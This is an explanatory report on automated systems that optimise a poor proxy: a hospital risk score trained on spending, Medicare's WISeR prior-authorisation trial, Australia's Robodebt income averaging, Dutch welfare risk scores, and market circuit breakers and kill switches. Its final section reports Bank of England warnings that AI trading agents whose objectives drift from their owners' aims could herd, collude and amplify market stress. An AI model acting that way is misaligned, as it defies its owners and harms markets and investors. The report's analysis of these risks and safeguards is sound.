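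Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how the gap affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital couldn't expect a better model to reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to forecast.

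### Training on a different target

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the same hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total spending, avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

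| Model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing patients for their chronic conditions instead of their total spending nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The patients chosen this way also accounted for almost as much avoidable spending as those chosen for total spending. Avoidable spending matters most for saving money, because these programmes save mainly by preventing emergencies and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total spending was therefore a questionable target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money.

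None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit. Someone with several stable conditions may gain little from an extra nurse. A count of conditions is a better proxy than spending, but it could still understate the needs of patients who have poor access to care and rarely see a doctor, because some of their illnesses may be undiagnosed.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

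### After the study

The developer, which the study doesn't name, repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health and spending. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

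They planned to include such improvements in a later version. Obermeyer and colleagues also offered other developers free help, according to *Research Insights*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The 84 per cent figure shows that the problem could be fixed, but it comes from an experiment on the developer's data and doesn't show how many hospitals changed the way they chose patients.

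The case has since become a standard example for people who check medical algorithms. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a tool that helps developers compare possible targets, and reports that it worked on this problem with data from only 1,024 patients. Such a tool can help only if someone has recorded a better target than spending.

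The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it using the same case. If the target is wrong, an input that improves the forecast can make the ranking of patients worse. For example, the number of visits to specialists last year may improve a forecast of spending, because people who see specialists tend to keep seeing them. But using it also lowers the score of a patient who needs a specialist and can't get an appointment.

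Routine monitoring is less developed than these research tools. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for checking whether models already in use produce biased results.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a 2020 request from Congress for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity. It gives the example of a kidney function formula that adjusted its result for Black patients and could have restricted their access to transplants. Anyone who reads that formula can see the adjustment, whereas the hospital score would have passed an inspection of its inputs because race wasn't among them.

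### Medicare's payment for avoided spending

Payment methods can also make lower spending an objective. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities, began a trial in January 2026 that pays technology firms a share of the spending they avoid. The trial is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, where "model" refers to the payment trial, not a statistical model.

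The firms carry out *prior authorisation*, which means deciding before a treatment whether the insurer will cover it. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely used it. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the trial one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

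The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set out the trial's design in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The trial runs for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors may treat a patient without seeking approval first, but the same firm then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

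The firms must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows their software to approve requests but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. If they provide the service anyway and Medicare denies the claim, they or their patients can appeal. CMS is also considering exempting doctors who get at least 90 per cent of their requests approved.

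CMS adjusts each firm's payment for speed, accuracy and doctors' experience of the process, but CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* explains that it calculates the payment "from requests that did not result in a paid claim". Avoided spending is therefore a proxy for avoided waste. An invented example shows how much the adjustments have to achieve. Suppose that a firm receives 100 requests for a $2,000 treatment, that 20 of them break Medicare's rules and that the firm keeps 10 per cent of the savings. Before any adjustment,

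payment = 0.10 × $2,000 × requests that end without a paid claim.

If the firm refuses only the 20 improper requests, it earns $4,000. If it also wrongly refuses ten others, and doctors get five of those decisions reversed, it earns $5,000. CMS would have to cut that payment by more than a fifth to make the wrong refusals unprofitable. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose out on care* (2026) reports that CMS has said it will penalise firms for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. But an appeal rate counts only the mistakes that somebody contests. Unless CMS audits the other refusals, it can't distinguish the five wrong ones, where patients gave up, from those that prevented waste.

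### The arguments for and against WISeR

CMS can reply that the old system also had a distorted objective. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. The request for applications cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. It also cites an earlier trial of prior authorisation for routine ambulance trips. Evaluators found that the trial had no adverse effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

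That trial is better evidence for prior authorisation than for the way WISeR pays for it. Medicare's ordinary contractors review requests in the existing programmes, and CMS describes payment from avoided spending as novel.

Critics doubt that having clinicians review refusals is a sufficient safeguard. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports their concern about *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation, especially under a heavy workload. They also object that doctors can't see how the firms' proprietary software evaluates a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records, argues that human reviewers help only if they have enough time to assess each case and the authority to overrule the software. The hospital study gives this argument some support, since doctors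 there corrected little of the score's bias, though they were choosing whom to help, not whom to refuse.

Many of the documented failures have been delays and technical faults. The EFF's records show that within three months CMS had sent queries or demands for corrective plans to at least four of the six firms. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the firm for Washington state, to submit a corrective plan because the firm had missed deadlines, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the trial. These failures don't show that the payment method caused wrongful refusals. WISeR started about six months after CMS announced it, and a rushed launch could explain much of the trouble.

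Doctors at the University of Washington also told the Seattle Times that firms had refused treatments for pain and incontinence that the doctors considered necessary (Fu, in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). In Texas, officials estimated that only 62 per cent of requests succeeded at the first attempt, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports. This figure is hard to interpret, because a first refusal may mean that the treatment was unnecessary, that a document was missing or that the reviewer was wrong.

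### Early results

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent estimate of WISeR's effect in October 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. They compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the trial and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states, and the other covered services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget adds that services outside the trial did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.

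Neprash said they couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of that care may only have been delayed, since approvals can take weeks and six months is a short period. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If patients like him stop seeking treatment, use of the service falls whether or not they needed the treatment.

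Total spending will be an even poorer guide. Skin substitutes made up 83 per cent of national spending on the covered services in 2024, according to figures from the health policy organisation KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The average price per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. CMS introduced national standard payment rates for these products on the day the trial officially began, and expected them to cut spending by nearly 90 per cent in 2026. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* concludes that this change will probably save far more than prior authorisation, which has no direct effect on prices.

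In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before starting it. Senate Democrats tried and failed to end it that summer, and CMS plans to add more services.

CMS could learn more about wrongful refusals by having independent clinicians review a random sample, including cases in which nobody resubmitted or appealed. It also needs to monitor the right health outcomes. The ambulance trial's evaluators looked at emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths, but those measures might miss a patient who goes without an injection for back pain and stays at home in pain.

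## Income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits. It used a simple calculation and no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, it took a person's income for the year, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and worked out what benefit the person should have received. This gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings, so the scheme demanded money they did not owe.

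### How averaging invents a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a figure for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the yearly figures with the earnings that people had reported while claiming. When the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, it used the fortnightly average of the yearly figure.

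To see what can go wrong, take a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight (all amounts are in Australian dollars). The first $100 of earnings makes no difference, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents until nothing is left:

benefit = 550 − 0.5 × (income − 100).

Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit, then has no work in the other 13 and draws the full benefit of $550 each fortnight. They have followed the rules and owe nothing. But their income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be $100. The calculation therefore treats $450 of every payment as overpaid and produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850.

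| Earnings over the year | Benefit drawn | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in all 26 fortnights | $100 in all 26 | $0 | $0 |
| $2,000 in 13, nothing in 13 | $550 in the 13 without work | $0 | $5,850 |
| $2,000 in 20, nothing in 6 | $550 in the 6 without work | $0 | $3,300 |
| $200 in 13, nothing in 13 | $550 in all 26 | $650 | $0 |

In the third row, the average income is too high for any benefit, so the person has to pay back everything they received while out of work. In the last row, averaging makes the opposite error and misses a real overpayment of $50 in each fortnight with earnings. Some of these errors would cancel out in a national total, but that doesn't help someone with a false debt of $5,850.

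Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explained on Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year. A student who leaves benefits for a full-time job in January, halfway through Australia's tax year, is in the same position as the person in the second row.

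Income averaging could be correct and lawful in some cases. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income had been regular. Robodebt used the same calculation without that evidence.

### Warnings before the launch

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. A summary of its report by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a 2014 analysis in which Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. The two figures differed in just over 95 per cent of cases. This shows that averaging rarely gave the right answer, but not how much money was wrong, since a debt that was a few dollars out would count as different.

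The department ran a pilot in May and June 2015 with 1,000 people and then another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who didn't supply better information, but if most people don't reply, it becomes the normal method. Between mid-2017 and the end of the scheme, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated, depending on the year and the version of the programme.

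In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had also warned that debts based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department told Human Services in January 2015 that the law would have to change before the plan could go ahead. Human Services responded by taking words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" out of its proposal. In the version that went to a cabinet committee in March, it said the way officials assessed income would not change.

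Both departments knew that ministers wanted savings, and the government eventually budgeted for $4.8 billion from the scheme. In effect, savings were the objective and the scheme's debts were a proxy for money that people owed. Human Services kept using this proxy after the public began to complain. It said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics replied that this meant an error rate of 20 per cent. Both figures are misleading because they count false debts produced by averaging as successes. The hospitals that ranked patients by cost made a similar mistake when they judged a score by how well it predicted spending.

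### The burden of proof

The online version of the scheme started in July 2016. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, it began as a limited release and was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by the weeks before Christmas.

Human Services had legal powers to obtain people's fortnightly pay records, but under Robodebt it left that work to the people it suspected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. Recipients had to find old payslips and bank statements and submit them online. A new law removed the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, so Human Services could pursue old claims even if people no longer had the paperwork.

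This reversed the usual burden of proof. When people did not respond, the scheme assumed that their income had been steady. It was therefore most likely to apply averaging to those least able to correct it, such as people who had moved house, were ill or had lost touch with a former employer.

The department added interest to some debts and passed many to private collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered. It could also take money directly. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink, the department's benefits service, took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne.

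The New Daily (2023) puts the number of victims at 433,000. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about $2,000 each. The Royal Commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters, and was confident there had been others. Human Services had markers on its files for vulnerable people, but the Commission called this protection hopelessly inadequate.

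The scheme also made a net loss of $565 million, not counting the compensation that the government agreed to in 2025. It delivered an estimated $406 million of the $4.8 billion in budgeted savings, and cost $971 million to run and wind up.

### How much of this was due to automation?

The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Automation explains the scale, because staff could not have sent 20,000 notices a week if they had checked each case properly.

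The first version of the scheme, in 2015, was manual and already relied on averaging. In early 2017, after a press outcry, the minister brought back a manual step for any debt calculated by averaging. The scheme then continued for more than two and a half years. A person who applies a false formula by hand gets the same wrong answer as a computer. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer could reject the average and ask for the real pay records.

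Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in 2016 that the process couldn't identify the information needed to investigate a case properly, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns.

### Why appeals did not stop the scheme sooner

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from actual fortnightly pay records. This was the first of his five such rulings, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the transcript of a minister's remarks. The minister said the tribunal had objected to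 the use of averaging in at least 424 cases.

Human Services did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case and the ruling would have become public. First-tier rulings on benefits were not published, so the department could accept a defeat, correct one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. It also did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings, and then justified ignoring those rulings partly because not all members agreed.

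The 424 cases were about one for every thousand people affected. An appeals system can work well for the people who use it and still leave the rule in place for everyone else. Medicare's WISeR trial has a similar weakness if it relies on appeals to reveal wrongful refusals.

The other checks depended on information from the departments themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and asked for the legal advice. Social Services first held back the 2014 advice and sent only a new opinion that supported averaging. When it handed over the 2014 advice, it falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme in response. The Ombudsman relied on Social Services' assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited his report as proof that it was.

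In 2018 Social Services paid an outside law firm for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Human Services recalculated the debt within days, and the Commission found that the government then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government used the same approach when Deanna Amato brought a case in June.

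By then government lawyers had advised that Masterton had good prospects, and in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging that led ministers to act. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging.

The officials' defence that they were only continuing an old practice has some merit. Averaging had existed for years, some of the officials were not lawyers, and the Commission found no evidence that the two who first proposed the scheme knew at that stage that it was unlawful. The defence is much weaker from 2017 onwards, when officials had the tribunal's reasoning and avoided asking for independent advice.

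### Compensation and the corruption inquiry

The government settled the first Robodebt class action in 2020. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) describes it as a payout of more than $1.8 billion, but most of this was cancelled debt. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* gives the figures as $1.76 billion of forgiven debts and $112 million of compensation.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, and the lawyers administering it expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. An equal split among all of the roughly 450,000 class members would give each a little over $1,000, but only those who registered can receive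 a payment.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as the trade magazine IDM reported in *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. It opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026).

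NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names them as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation can't be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The Royal Commission had been harsher. It said he allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question, which is compatible with the NACC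 clearing him of corruption.

### Australia's plans for automated decisions

The NACC made no new recommendations, because the government had already changed how departments prepare cabinet submissions and answer the Ombudsman. Those changes address officials who mislead other officials, but not officials who use a bad formula they believe in.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and outside experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle. Progress on the legal framework has been slow. In March 2026, the independent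 MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

Publishing the rules would be especially useful for a system like Robodebt. Outsiders would struggle to find the flaw in a model with thousands of parameters, but anyone who knows that a department divides yearly income by 26 needs only a few minutes to find an example where this produces a false debt. Publication wouldn't be enough on its own, because critics understood the problem by early 2017 and the government carried on. For the same reason, an auditor that can only monitor and report might have achieved little more than the tribunal did.

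IDM reports that in October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so. One agency stated publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight, while it was using an automated system to calculate fees. The review recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning. Covering every type matters because a law that covers only AI systems, as the EU AI Act does, could fail to cover Robodebt.

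### Two Dutch risk scores

Two systems in the Netherlands did use scores learned from data. The Dutch tax authority used one to score childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials checked the riskiest. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

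A mistaken risk score should do less harm than a mistaken average, because it leads to an investigation, and the investigator may find nothing wrong. In the childcare case this protection was weak. The model's output didn't include the reasons for a high score, and the tax authority enforced the rules so strictly that a small paperwork error could cost parents a whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. A fairer score would have changed which parents officials investigated, but not how harsh the penalties were.

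Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system with Smart Check, which scored applications for social assistance to help decide which needed a closer look. Its developers left out nationality and gender. In tests on past cases, the system still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank.

The city then piloted the model on new applications. The bias came back in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding the ones with problems. The city dropped the project in 2023.

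The pilot could catch these faults because it used live cases, compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to help, and counted mistakes separately for different groups. In earlier tests on old data, the bias had appeared to be under control. Robodebt had no comparable trial to check whether its debts were correct once people started receiving them.

Yet Human Services had stronger warnings than Amsterdam did. It had found in its own analysis that averaging nearly always gave a different answer from a manual calculation, and in its pilot that most people didn't reply. But it had not set any result that would make it stop. The cabinet committee considered the scheme in March 2015, and by the time the pilot began in May, the government was already counting on the savings.

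## Trading halts, order limits and kill switches

Stock markets have rules set in advance for when trading must stop, whereas the officials behind Robodebt had no such rules for their scheme. An order must first pass limits at the firm that sends it, then a price band on the individual share. If the whole market falls far enough, a *circuit breaker* pauses trading. Firms and exchanges also have *kill switches*, controls that stop one system, or a class of systems, from acting.

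Most of these controls are themselves fixed rules with no machine learning, and they date from before AI agents could trade.

### Limits at the firm

Until the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. A broker's computers must now check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if it would put the customer over a credit limit or the broker over a capital limit, if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker chooses the limits, and the check takes a fraction of a second.

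The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, which has applied since January 2018, requires similar checks and adds rules for algorithms that malfunction. Once a strategy has traded a set number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange at once. Exchanges must have one too, partly in case a firm can't withdraw its own orders.

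A cap on the size of each order does little against a program that sends many small ones. A thousand orders for 500 shares would each pass a limit of 1,000 shares but add up to 500,000. Limits on a firm's total position can prevent this, but only if they can block orders.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest dealers in US shares, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it had installed new software incorrectly, not because of a forecasting error. The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

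According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers in preparation for a new service for small investors' orders. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders for the new service arrived, the eighth server ran the old function instead.

That function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the full amount. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to a different part of the program without testing whether the function still stopped. It no longer did, so Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

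The market access rule had been in force for about a year, but the SEC found several gaps in Knight's controls. Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with those that had come in. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. The tool for monitoring the firm's positions sent no automatic alerts, so someone had to be watching it to notice a problem.

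Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and this started the old function on those servers too.

This is strong evidence for automatic limits, since about $10 million would have been lost while a person took a minute to think after an alarm. It also supports stopping first and looking for the cause afterwards. It is weaker evidence for where to set the limit. A $2 million cap on everything a large dealer does would interrupt ordinary business many times a day, and staff who keep overriding a limit may stop taking it seriously.

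### Price bands on single shares

Once an order leaves the firm, it is subject to a price band. US exchanges introduced the present system, *Limit Up-Limit Down*, in 2013 in response to the 2010 flash crash. Its rule for large companies' shares, which Wang and Saxena simulated, keeps trades within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes and pauses trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. The band is 10 per cent for most other shares above $3 and wider for cheaper ones. Some bands also widen near the close.

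If a share's recent average price is $100 and the price band is 5%, an order to sell at any price can't trade below $95. Exchanges' computers apply the band to every order automatically. It would have stopped most of the trades at absurd prices in May 2010. The exchange that lists the share starts any pause in trading and ends it with an auction.

The band moves with the recent average price, so a steady fall may never trigger a pause. A share that falls steadily by 6 per cent every five minutes is only about 3 per cent below its recent average at any moment, so it could lose about 31 per cent in half an hour without a pause. For the same reason, the pause never started after the false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

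Price bands that are sensible for a single share can also interrupt trades that would have brought the prices of related securities back into line. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, many of them exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. Arbitrageurs can't safely trade a fund against the shares it holds when some of those shares have stopped trading, or when trading in the fund itself might pause before they finish.

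### Market-wide circuit breakers

The US market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. If the index falls 7 per cent, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies from 3.25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, trading ends for the day, whatever the time. The exchanges' systems impose these halts automatically. Trading in share options and index futures stops as well, so that sellers can't move to those markets.

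Such a pause can help by giving buyers who have held back, as they did in 1987 and 2010, a chance to look for news, raise cash and return. It can't help if they have read the news and agree with the sellers.

US exchanges have used the present breaker in only one month, March 2020, when the covid pandemic reached the United States.

| Day in March 2020 | Time trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
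|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9.35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9.30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12.56 p.m. | −5.2% |

A working group set up by the exchanges, which were assessing their own rule, concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. That is a reasonable reading, because the index never reached the 13 per cent level on any of the four days. However, it closed more than 7 per cent down on three of them, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen without a pause.

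### China's breaker

China had a much worse experience with its breaker, which took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day, with about six minutes of trading between them. On Thursday it hit the first limit soon after the market opened, and the second within about two minutes of reopening. The regulator withdrew the breaker that night.

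The Chinese circuit breaker's limits were badly chosen for a market where prices had moved by 5 per cent on many days in 2015, and they were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone still holding shares had good reason to sell at once, because they could see that the market was close to shutting for the day. In the US, prices must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts only 15 minutes.

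The breaker was only part of the problem, because investors were already worried about the economy, the falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices rose on the first day without the breaker but fell much further later in the month. The two early closures are therefore good evidence that a halt can speed up selling, but not that the breaker caused the decline.

### Selling before the halt

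Economists call this rush the *magnet effect*, because the price seems to be drawn to the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains it with a model of two kinds of investor, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little whenever the price falls to keep their debts under control. They can't do this during a halt, and if it is long enough, they might be ruined before they can trade again, so they have to repay their loans before it starts.

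When optimists sell their shares, pessimists will buy them only at a lower price. Investors anticipate this, so the price starts to drop before it reaches the limit that triggers a halt. The circuit breaker therefore makes prices more volatile near the limit and a halt more likely.

A much simpler version shows how this becomes a feedback loop. Suppose that shares would be worth 10 per cent less if trading stopped. If each 1 per cent fall in price raises the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points, the expected loss from a halt grows by 0.5 per cent, and the price falls by that much again. In general,

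feedback gain = loss of value in a halt × rise in the chance of a halt for each 1 per cent fall.

Here the loss of value is in per cent and the gain is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the original fall doubles. Close to the limit, the same 1 per cent fall might raise the chance of a halt by 12 points. The gain is then 1.2, and the price runs all the way to the limit. (These numbers are invented.)

The effect should be strong when a halt is long, the limit is close and investors have borrowed heavily. China's second limit met the first two conditions. The argument applies less well to the US halts of March 2020, which lasted 15 minutes. On 16 March trading stopped about a second after the open, so traders had no time to rush to sell shares that morning, although they had been able to react overnight in futures.

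An older American case lies between the two. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour under the rules of the time. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, and the exchanges closed early. They widened the limits the next year. On this evidence, a short pause looks fairly safe if the next limit is far away. A limit that ends trading for the day should be set at a level the market almost never approaches.

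### Proposals for AI agents in 2026

The idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading gained attention after *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden was concerned that AI agents might amplify a market fall by responding to the same trigger in the same way, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners intended. She raised the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

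The speech is more tentative than Seers (2026), which described these as measures under consideration. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on experiments with simulated markets, to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. Breeden said this work could explore market-wide stops, whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, and whether the agents' objectives could include public policy aims. She did not say what would trigger a stop or who would order one.

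Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that agents at different institutions could add to volatility and to pressure on liquidity if many of them respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

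Jonathan Hall, an outside member of that committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He may not have changed his mind, since the first statement was about the present and the second about what could happen.

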